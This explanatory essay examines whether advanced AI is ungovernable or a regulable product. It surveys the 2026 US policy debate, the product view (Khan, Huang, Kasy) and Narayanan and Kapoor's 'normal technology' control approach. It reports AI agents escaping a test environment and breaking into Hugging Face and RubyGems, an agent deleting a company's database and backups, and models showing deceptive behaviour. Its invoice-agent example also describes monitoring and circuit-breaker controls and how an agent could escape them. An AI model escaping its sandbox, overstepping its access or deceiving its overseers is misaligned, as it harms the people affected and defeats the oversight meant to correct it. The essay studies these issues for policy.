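# Is advanced AI ungovernable, or a product that people can choose to regulate?

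## Who builds advanced AI, and what the disagreement is about

In the political debate of 2026, "advanced AI" mostly means frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies build them, and people disagree about whether the law can control what those companies make. On the product view, AI is something companies make, and legislators can regulate it as they regulate other products. On the uncontrollability view, sufficiently capable AI systems would not stay under human control. The inevitability claim is that AI development will go ahead whatever governments decide.

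In the United States, the argument intensified in the autumn of 2026. Voters gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Two Democratic senators nevertheless publicly doubted that Congress could keep up with AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona said that the structure of the two chambers "cannot match the speed of it", and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland compared the Senate to a glacier beside a rushing stream. Nat Kendall-Taylor of the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the framing of issues affects public opinion, quoted both men in The Contrarian in December and objected that such talk makes AI companies seem untouchable.

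Neither senator had given up, though. Gallego had asked in September for a Senate select committee on AI (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Van Hollen had promised to pursue AI safety legislation within 100 days if his colleagues made him majority leader (IBTimes UK, *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*), but they chose Chuck Schumer. Their complaint was about how Congress works. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was worried about the technology itself, and told the Senate that many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say we cannot control it (WPXI, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed any moratorium on the ground that the country would lose its edge to China (NEPM, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). The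 word "ungovernable" could cover all of these worries, even though they are about different things, namely Congress, the technology and competition with China.

### How companies make and sell a frontier model

Work on a frontier model starts with chips. Nvidia and a few other firms design processors that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, and cloud companies install them by the thousand in data centres, with the power and cooling they need.

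Training begins with a network of adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. The developer feeds the network text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts the next token. An algorithm then nudges the numbers in a direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of tokens, the predictions come to reflect grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. Engineers call this stage pretraining. They then train the model towards narrower goals, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or code that passes its tests.

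Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Engineers don't write the weights by hand and can't list everything the model will do by inspecting them, so developers learn about its behaviour largely by testing it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers attempt it mainly in the later stages of training, where they use rewards to shape the model's behaviour and then test the result, whereas a brake designer builds to a specification from the start.

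To answer a customer, the company loads the weights onto chips and computes the reply token by token. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access, so they can alter a model, monitor its use or cut a customer off. Other companies publish their weights. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) describes Ergo, an "open-weight" model that Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos unveiled in December 2026. Anyone may download, modify and run it, and Amazon cannot recall the copies. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters (here, weights) and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At one or two bytes per parameter, the file is about 1.1 to 2.2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, although running the model takes far more hardware than most people own.

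An AI agent is a model running in a loop. A surrounding program passes the model's output to software tools such as a browser or a command line and feeds the results back, so the system can take many actions in sequence. Agents can therefore act on other people's computers. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Agents also raise Anthropic's income because they take more steps and so use more tokens per task, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

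Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay per token, and some from subscriptions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. That revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Figures from Sacra, a company that compiles business data, imply about $35 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. The 11,900 or so customers who each brought in at least $100,000 accounted for 74% of it, and about 40 million smaller customers for the rest. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. That was 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The company still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion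 over the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

Anthropic has promised its suppliers sums that are an order of magnitude larger. Daily Sabah reports commitments of more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, much of it non-cancellable. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, including agreements that are still conditional. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda among the counterparties. Google and Amazon are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders.

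Few organisations can compete in advanced AI. Daily Sabah lists OpenAI, SpaceX, Google and Meta as Anthropic's competitors. China has serious developers too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) names Alibaba beside Meta among the established companies that aim at superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people in almost every field. Universities and governments have mostly dropped out of the work. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

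The companies that build advanced AI have addresses, suppliers, invoices and, in Anthropic's case, a prospectus, so an inspector would know where to find them. The companies also have money for lobbying, and many customers and creditors who would suffer from a sudden shutdown.

### Controllability and governability

Controllability is whether an AI system's operators can steer, correct or stop it once it is running. Governability is whether public authorities can decide if and how companies and others build, release and use AI systems.

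A state can regulate the people who work on something dangerous even if nobody can control the thing itself once it is released. For example, nobody can steer or recall a pathogen that has escaped from a laboratory and is spreading from person to person, but the state can license the laboratory, inspect it, forbid certain experiments and close it down. People usually conclude that biosafety law has to act before a release, and hardly anyone thinks the behaviour of viruses makes the law pointless.

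An AI system can also be controllable but outside a government's authority. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may have a tool that does exactly what they want without any authority knowing about it. If an army has an AI system that reliably follows its orders, the parliament of a neighbouring country has no say over that system.

Governability and controllability partly depend on each other. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) summarises bills including the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. The act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down. Such a law assumes that governments can regulate developers, and tries to use that power to make AI systems controllable. But if engineers do not know how to build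 a switch that works on a very capable system, a legal requirement may not produce one. Losing control of a system also means losing some governability, because fining the developer does not retrieve a system that is already running on other people's machines.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recalls that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The episode is fairly direct evidence that a government can interrupt the sale of a frontier model by a company on its own territory. It is weaker evidence that a government can do so durably or by settled rules, and it is no evidence about whether anyone could stop a superintelligence that was already running.

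### Four claims inside the word "ungovernable"

A person who calls AI ungovernable may be making any of four claims, and what supports one often doesn't support the others.

Sanders's remark about control is a version of the claim that people cannot control a running system, or could not control one much more capable than today's. Evidence for or against this claim comes from tests of whether operators can halt and correct existing systems, from incidents in which systems did things nobody had authorised, and from whether overseers can still follow a model's reasons. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as the models get more powerful. All such evidence concerns present systems. Since nobody has a superintelligence to test, extending the evidence to one requires an argument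 about what changes as capability grows, and experts disagree about this. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" and an "extinction doctrine" whose adherents largely agree on how fast and how far AI will develop but disagree about whether the operators of a superintelligence could keep it under control.

Whether anyone can stop AI development depends partly on how many organisations could train a frontier model, how well governments can track chips, and whether developers ever hold back. Developers sometimes do hold back. Phillips reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. The record on chips is mixed. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. They also report that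 in November the department moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The loophole is evidence that developers can get around the controls, though the approvals suggest that Washington also chose to allow part of the flow.

Johnson's argument about China, as stated, is that the United States could stop developing advanced AI but would then fall behind, though it is often read as a claim that stopping is impossible. The historian Niall Ferguson comes closer to saying that a single government cannot stop it. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, in The Irish Times, reports his view that two arms races are under way, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China, and that the rivalry between the states largely explains why Washington leaves the companies alone. He thinks the companies cannot be restrained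 without a US–China agreement. If he is right, the two governments may be able to stop development only by acting together.

Another complaint, which the two senators voiced, is that legislatures are too slow, or too beholden to the industry, to govern AI. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, guessed in March 2026 that perhaps 25 of some 430 House members were following AI policy seriously, according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told NPR that Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists". One could test for slowness by looking at the time from proposal to statute and the expertise of members and staff, and for capture by looking at campaign money and whose objections kill which bills. The remedies also differ, since a select committee does nothing about donations.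 Cochrane added that Texas, Florida and Utah had moved ahead in the meantime, and the Commerce Department showed in June that the executive can act quickly when it wants to. The evidence so far therefore supports a conclusion about Congress, not about government in general.

The remaining claim is that governments can act now but will lose the ability later. That depends on whether the cost of training a dangerous model falls, whether more developers publish weights that nobody can recall, and whether the economy comes to rely so heavily on AI spending that no government dares interrupt it. (Kendall-Taylor mentions that some experts think the United States would already have been in recession without such spending.) CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* reports that Van Hollen wants Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train their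 successors, because people might lose the capacity to intervene. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a less dramatic mechanism, which they call regulatory debt. Congress never dealt with the markets for data and cloud computing on which AI companies now build, and each new fix is harder than the last. A supporter of the product view can accept that governments may lose the ability to act and treat it as a reason to hurry.

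Sanders cites experts who say that people cannot control the technology, and he wants Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. These positions are consistent because "ungovernable" can refer to the system or to its development, and a ban would apply to companies before the system exists. The case for a ban depends on superintelligence being uncontrollable and its development being governable. A legislator who closes a pathogen laboratory reasons the same way. Many others who fear loss of control share Sanders's position, among them the campaigners of a new group called Irreplaceable, who want a halt to all frontier development and take the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as their model.

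Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Some of them also think that the race to build it will go on regardless, so the democracies have to win it. A person can therefore believe that superintelligence is inevitable without believing that it is uncontrollable, or the other way around. Only someone who believes both has grounds for thinking that a ban would be needed but useless.

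## The argument that AI is a product and so can be regulated

Supporters of the product view start from who builds AI and end with what a legislature can do about it. Few of them spell out every step, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People design, train and operate advanced AI systems.
2. They do so for companies that want to make a profit.
3. Companies answer to the law and respond to costs.
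4. Societies have governed dangerous products before.
5. So societies can govern AI.

This conclusion is about governability. Some supporters also conclude that people can control the systems themselves, which needs an argument of its own.

### The main versions

Nat Kendall-Taylor of the FrameWorks Institute argues in the December op-ed in The Contrarian that Nvidia's chips, ChatGPT and Claude are "products designed, produced, and operated by humans", so US law applies to them, US lawmakers can regulate them and, most important in Kendall-Taylor's view, humans control them. The op-ed mainly disputes the claim that AI is inevitable, whether made as a promise (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written of "massive prosperity") or as a forecast of doom. People who think that nothing can stop AI don't ask for laws to stop it, and so the prediction comes true. Kendall-Taylor wants strong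 regulation of the companies but doesn't say what the rules should be.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (the US agency for consumer protection and competition) from 2021 to 2025, argues more specifically that existing laws apply to AI companies. Her op-ed appeared in The New York Times around the end of September 2026, just after President Trump and leading AI executives had announced a voluntary safety accord. WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026) gives its title as *There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the AI Giants. Use Them*. Khan criticizes the executives for talking as if no laws applied to them. Product liability law covers defective or dangerous goods, and tort law forbids companies to act negligently or recklessly. Consumer protection law can apply when a business injures people by neglecting precautions. Criminal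 law covers worse conduct, and executives can be personally liable. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* reports that she had already said on social media that there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

As further evidence, Khan cites railroads, national banks, pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy, all of which the United States built and regulated. She draws on those regimes for new laws that she thinks Congress should pass. She suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision, and breaking up companies that control a critical technology together with its inputs and distribution.

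Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, agrees that existing law applies. He wants no new regulation until a gap in the existing rules is clear, Whiteside reports in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*. "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product," he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein in September, in an interview that Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026) summarises. He called AI developers "companies with agency" and said they could hold back anything they believed to be unsafe, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). He also wants the industry to go "as fast as we can", as he told CBS News in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. Nvidia sells the chips, so he gains from speed, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't make them wrong.

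Khan and Huang can therefore cite the same statutes and still disagree about whether Congress needs to do more. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want Congress to create a new expert agency, argue that regulatory debt grows when governments rely on laws meant for other industries. This criticism applies much more to Huang's position than to Khan's.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Maximilian Kasy argue more generally that people can choose the direction a technology takes. In his 2024 Project Syndicate op-ed, *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong*, Acemoglu agrees that any technology, from cars and drugs to lawnmowers, should be as safe as possible, but argues that what ultimately matters is who controls it, what they want from it and which rules they face. He wants developers to build AI that complements workers instead of replacing them, a subject he described to Fortune (2026) as his "bugbear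 for almost two decades". His concern is therefore what kind of AI companies build, which a test for defects would not settle.

*The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (Kasy, 2025) defines AI as the construction of systems that maximise a measurable objective, and says that somebody has to choose the objective. A company might choose to maximise advertising clicks, or to reject job applicants who are likely to join a union. Software that does this well works as its owner intended, so the people it harms have a dispute with the owner. Kasy concludes that the main conflicts over AI are between groups of people, and that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy decides what the systems are for.

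He also explains why so few organisations do. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind fitted an equation to the prediction error L of language models:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}} + L_0$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, A and B are constants, and L₀ is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. Because the exponents are small, reducing the error takes large increases in scale. Halving the first term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much data. Training computation grows with the product of the two, so halving both terms takes roughly 90 times as much computation. Prediction error is only a proxy for usefulness, and developers have since found other ways to improve models, such as using more computation for each answer. But the equation helps to explain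 why developers spent so heavily on scale and why universities could not keep up.

This concentration makes AI easier to regulate, since there are few firms to inspect, but Kasy regards the concentration as the problem. He proposes institutions in which the people affected by a system help choose its objective, such as panels whose members are drawn by lot, like a jury.

### Four meanings of "product"

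In its plainest sense, a product is something that people have made. A bridge is one, and so is a poem. The premise that people design, train and operate AI systems needs nothing more than this, and it is true of every system in use. (It would become less true if AI systems came to train their own successors.)

"Product" can also mean something a company sells. The premises about profit and costs depend on this sense, because they assume the maker has customers, insurers or investors to lose.

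Lawyers often use "product" more narrowly, to mean an item whose maker or seller is liable for its defects under product liability law. US courts have not settled whether every AI system is a product in this sense, as the blog decadeseven notes. Khan's argument depends only partly on whether AI is a product in this sense. A prosecutor who charges a company with hacking, or a regulator who accuses it of deceiving consumers, doesn't have to show that the software was a product.

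The remaining sense of "product" is the one in Kasy's remark that AI progress is "a product of human choices". Here the word means that AI progress could have gone differently and that the public may decide how it goes. The argument's conclusion depends on this sense, as do most of Khan's precedents. Legislators, for example, decide the terms on which banks may exist, even though a bank is not an item sold in a shop.

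When The Contrarian op-ed declares that AI is neither good nor evil but "a product", it is easy to confuse the claim that companies choose to build AI with the claim that the public can choose to regulate it. Anthropic's choice to build Claude doesn't show that voters had a choice, and neither does the "agency" that Huang attributes to the companies. To get from a company's choice to a public one, the argument needs the premise that companies answer to the law and respond to costs, so much depends on how true that is.

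### Do companies answer to law and costs?

Companies are formally subject to the law, and the US government can act without a new statute, as Anthropic found in June. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. But Khan's claim that the law already covers AI companies describes the statutes more than the behaviour of officials. She herself writes that money in politics stops even popular bills from getting a vote, that judges are lenient towards corporate lawbreaking, and that the Trump administration has stopped enforcing the law against wealthy interests.

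Companies have a financial reason to prevent harm when they have to pay for it. If a known defect is likely to produce expensive claims, decadeseven argues, then testing and prompt repair become business decisions. Insurers and investors also start asking about past failures. But some harms never cost the company anything. Kasy gives the example of a health insurer that collects medical data under strict privacy protection. Each patient can reasonably agree to share, because nobody can tell from the results whether a given person took part. The insurer then learns which publicly visible traits predict a disease and refuses cover to everyone with those traits. No single patient could have prevented this by withholding their records.

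Competition also discourages companies from slowing down. Klein asked Huang about a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI developers say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Dina reports that Huang rejected this and answered that nobody is pushing the companies to ship untested products. A company can always delay a release, as Huang says, but it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, as the employees fear. A rule that binds all of the rivals would remove much of that disadvantage, so the employees' letter supports regulation, and Huang's answer is a weak argument against it.

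### How far do the precedents carry over?

Governments have regulated dangerous technologies, but usually late. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reviews the American record. A court effectively outlawed hydraulic gold mining in 1884, twelve years after Mark Twain published a description of the ruined hillsides. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission five years after the 1929 stock market crash. Doctors were familiar with black lung disease by the mid-19th century, but the federal government did not regulate the coal dust that causes it until 1969.

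Many people died or lost their livelihoods because of those delays, but the country could still legislate afterwards. The precedents are therefore good evidence about AI harms that a society can absorb and learn from, such as fraud, bad medical advice and most computer break-ins, but poor evidence about harm that nobody could undo. Anyone who expects irreversible harm needs precedents in which the check comes first, such as the requirement that drug companies test a new medicine before selling it. Even that comparison is imperfect, because a drug remains the same molecule after approval, whereas a developer can retrain a model and a customer can connect it to new tools.

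### Four hard cases

The argument fits a chatbot that a listed company sells by subscription. It fits other things less well.

| Case | Did people make it? | For profit? | Does the maker answer to law and costs? | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights that anyone can download | Yes | Sometimes | The publisher does, if known; later users often don't | Limits on publishing dangerous information |
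| A model used only inside its developer | Yes | Yes, though nobody buys it | Yes, apart from duties that depend on a sale | Bank supervision, nuclear licensing |
| A state-run project | Yes | No | Mostly to its own government | Arms control, parliamentary budgets |
| An engineered pathogen | Yes | Possibly | The laboratory does | Laboratory licensing |

Downloadable weights may have no seller. Even when a large company publishes them, as Amazon did with Ergo, the comparison with cars fails because the company can't recall the copies as a carmaker recalls a faulty model. Nor will insurers be able to restrain an anonymous hobbyist by raising premiums. Huang's advice is sound here, because the developer can't control the weights after publishing them. These models are also widely used, if Huang is right that the market share of open models has risen from 20% to 70%. That claim appears in 董's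 *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese report of the Klein interview. Huang has a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia's chips can run them whoever publishes them.

The rule "don't ship the product" doesn't help with a model that has never left its developer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from a test, as did those that had hacked an online coding service called RubyGems months earlier, Common Dreams reports. OpenAI had not sold these agents to anyone. Laws against hacking and negligence can still apply, but product liability normally depends on selling or distributing something. Huang had a second rule for this case. If the developers say that they cannot contain their experiments, he told Klein, "we have to shut the labs down". Enforcing that rule requires an official with the authority to inspect a laboratory before anything has gone wrong,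 whereas a liability suit comes afterward. Among Khan's models, bank supervision fits best because, as she explained to WBOI, the government helps to monitor risk inside the bank.

Threats to profit do not work on a state-run project, and the law loses most of its force, because a ministry has no shareholders and the government that would have to prosecute it gave it its orders. Literary Hub's *The story of humans versus machines*, an extract from Kasy's book, counts the secret police of autocratic states among those who set AI's objectives, and mentions the use of AI to choose which homes to bomb in Gaza. State-run projects are still a matter of political choice. Citizens of a democracy can vote to end their own country's project, but they have to rely on diplomacy to influence another country's.

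### What follows from the fact that people made it

The engineered pathogen is a different sort of test, because every premise can be true of it. Suppose a drug company designs a virus in a licensed laboratory, hopes to profit from it and would suffer badly from an accident. If the virus escapes, it is out of control even though every premise is true, so the premises cannot prove that an AI system is controllable.

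Because people made AI, they could have chosen not to make it or to make something else. Controlling it afterwards depends on whether anyone can predict what it will do, notice when it goes wrong and intervene in time. Making something is neither necessary for controlling it, since people dam rivers they did not make, nor sufficient. The inference from making to controlling is weaker for an AI model than for most machines, because nobody wrote the model's weights by hand.

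Kendall-Taylor's op-ed says that humans make AI and that it is "therefore" subject to US law, US lawmakers and human control. Human manufacture is good support for the claims about law and lawmakers, at least for companies on American soil, but almost no support for the claim about control. AI systems may still be controllable. People also make things they can control, such as modern lawnmowers, which stop when the user lets go of the handle. Finding out whether people could control a very capable AI system takes evidence about the system itself.

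The product view can hold even if advanced AI can't be contained. Huang, in his rule about shutting the laboratories, and Senator Sanders, in his case for a ban on superintelligence, both reason that if nobody can contain such a system, nobody should be allowed to build it. They disagree about whether it can be contained. Both assume that governments can stop a company from building something, which is the part of the argument that the premises do support.

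### Humanlike language about agents

Kendall-Taylor also objects to talking about AI agents as if they were people. After the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Contrarian op-ed, policymakers discussed the "rogue agents" as if they were characters from the film *Terminator 2*, with emotions and motives of their own. The op-ed argues that such talk directs remedies at the agents, such as keeping them out or punishing them, and away from the companies that built them. Opinion research would have to test whether wording changes the policies that people support, but the worry about blame is plausible regardless. IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* reports Khan's remark that executives had described agents as going rogue while other reports suggested that the companies already knew their systems could behave like that. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout told the Los Angeles Times that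 many people treat OpenAI's claim not to have intended the break-ins as if it settled the matter.

In a 2023 interview quoted by the blog himaginary (2023), Acemoglu said that Hollywood and science fiction had conditioned people to imagine humanlike machines, and that he wasn't worried about an artificial general intelligence taking over humanity. The New Republic adds that talk of utopia and extinction is good for business at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both may be right about where fears of AI come from, but a forecast can resemble a film or suit a company and still be correct. AI's present harms don't count against such a forecast either. As Scott Alexander argued to Acemoglu in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, the fact that climate change contributes to wildfires now is no reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100.

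Some of the language deserves the criticism. Talk of revenge attributes a feeling to AI without evidence, and "rogue" suggests a loyal employee who went bad but leaves out the employer. Descriptions of goals are easier to defend, and the critics use them too. Kasy thinks the story of humans against machines is a mistake, yet he defines AI by the objective it maximises. In 董's account, Huang describes AI as software with an objective function and no will of its own. According to Dina, he also told Klein that alignment means telling the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. This is only necessary if the software can find ways that its makers had not thought of.

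Someone who says that a chess program is trying to trap the queen can predict its next few moves, and will expect it to use another square if the first one is blocked. This doesn't imply that the program is ambitious or cruel. Similarly, an engineer who is told that an agent "looked for another route when the firewall stopped it" knows to test the other routes. If she is told that "it malfunctioned", she will look for a broken part. It is harder to say whether a model has aims that stay the same from one situation to the next. A company sets an objective in training, but the finished model may behave as though it had a somewhat different one, and only testing can show how much the two differ.

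Describing AI in this way doesn't excuse its maker either. If a dog chases a cyclist, the owner isn't excused because the dog wanted to do it. decadeseven reports that California has enacted a similar rule for AI. A defendant cannot defend itself simply by saying that the system acted autonomously, though it may still dispute that its own conduct caused the harm. In ordinary speech, it is usually enough to name the company, as in "Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face", which makes clear both what the software did and who was running it.

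## AI as a normal technology that people keep under control

Whether people can control a very capable AI system depends partly on what the system can do and partly on what they let it do. Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize what people let it do in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to describe even major technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society over decades, while institutions have time to react, and argue that people can stay in control of it without a scientific breakthrough or drastic legislation.

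Narayanan and Kapoor make separate arguments about the speed of economic change and about safety. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the two arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

### Why better models change society slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Then people and firms adopt the products and gradually rearrange their work, organisations and laws around them. A new method can appear suddenly, but each later stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

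Developers can turn a method into a product quickly when mistakes do little harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in more places and collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

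Testing also misses problems. The software company Epic built a tool for hospitals that predicts sepsis. It looked accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its validation results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor catalogued about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. They think safety is a major reason.

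Adoption can be slow even where nobody is in danger. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar changes. They argue that even if models improved arbitrarily fast, the rest of society wouldn't speed up to match.

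Test scores are a poor guide to economic impact. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that exam mostly tests recalling and applying memorised information, which language models do well. It is a much weaker test of whether a model could prepare a legal filing, which has no single correct answer.

### How a capable system would gain power

In their safety argument, Narayanan and Kapoor replace the word "intelligence" with "capability", which is what a system can do, and "power", which is the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. AI adds to those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare an AI system with people who use AI, and doubt that the system would be meaningfully more capable.

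Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of losing control into three steps: AI systems become more capable, their capability gives them power, and powerful systems then act against human interests. They accept that capability will probably keep growing. People who hold the uncontrollability view tend to think that nobody could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they look to alignment to prevent harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit each system's power by limiting what it can reach. Even a model that can write excellent malware has little power without a network connection. Access also matters for less capable systems, since connecting a mediocre program to a power station gives it a great deal of power.

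Much depends on whether AI systems have only the power people grant them or can take more. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works well for passwords, budgets and other access that somebody has to hand over. It works less well for a system that is good at finding security flaws, which may gain access that nobody meant to give it.

### Controlling an agent that pays invoices

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods between the extremes of leaving every safety decision to the model and having a person approve every action. Engineers already use many of these methods for other software and machinery. Constant approval removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins.

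Suppose a wholesaler has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads 200 invoices a day, compares each with the original order and sends the money. A clerk who had to approve all 200 would probably stop reading them within a few weeks.

The company could first audit the agent by running it on last year's invoices with some forgeries mixed in, and repeat the audit whenever the model changes. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent would get only the access it needs. It could pay existing suppliers up to £5,000 at a time, but couldn't add a supplier or change anyone's bank details. Monitoring software would compare each payment with the supplier's history and send unusual ones to the clerk, who might see five a day and have time to check them.

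The company also has to plan for failures. A fail-safe pauses payments if the order database goes offline. A circuit breaker stops all payments once the day's total reaches £100,000. To make payments reversible, the bank holds each one for 24 hours so the clerk can cancel it.

Suppose a criminal sends 60 forged invoices for £4,000 each, and the agent accepts them as genuine. If they come from an invented supplier, the agent can't pay any of them. If they appear to come from a real supplier, the money can only go to that supplier's usual account. The circuit breaker stops the agent after 25 invoices, and the clerk has a day to cancel those payments. The same limits would apply if the agent had misread its instructions or was pursuing some aim of its own. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by control without alignment. In their guide, they describe it as possible and not even "particularly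 hard".

The limits only work if the agent can't change them. An agent that found the password to the circuit breaker, or talked the clerk into releasing the payments, would escape much of this scheme. Companies also have to set the limits up. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a problem, tried to solve it and deleted the company's database and all its backups. A backup that the agent had no permission to delete would have saved the data. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary precautions can prevent a lot of harm, but it also suggests that some companies neglect them.

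### Market pressure and staged adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will mostly want these precautions, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it before anyone put it in charge of anything important.

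Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence that the market rewards safety. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better than Uber and Cruise, whose safety records were worse. But they also say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so a regulator was partly responsible for a result they attribute to the market. They offer social media as a counterexample. People found it hard to trace a harm to a particular feature, competitors copied each other's recommendation systems, and regulators were slow to act.

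Market pressure works best when customers can see the harm, trace it to the product and make its maker pay. The company that lost its database saw the harm and will presumably be more careful next time, as the theory predicts, but it had already given the agent enough access to delete everything. Either the agent had passed earlier trials or nobody had run any. Staged adoption is also a weak check on a system that behaves well on small tasks and badly on large ones.

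### Catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider. They use "speculative" in an unusual sense, to mean that the risk may turn out to be zero and that research may be able to settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, a 10% forecast of nuclear war reflects uncertainty about choices that nobody has made yet, and more data wouldn't remove much of it.

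Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticise the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI system that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources to make more. They argue that people would notice a system with so little common sense long before it controlled anything important. But this argument doesn't address deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to do what its developers intend until it has enough power to disobey them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and protect the networks and infrastructure that a misaligned system would attack.

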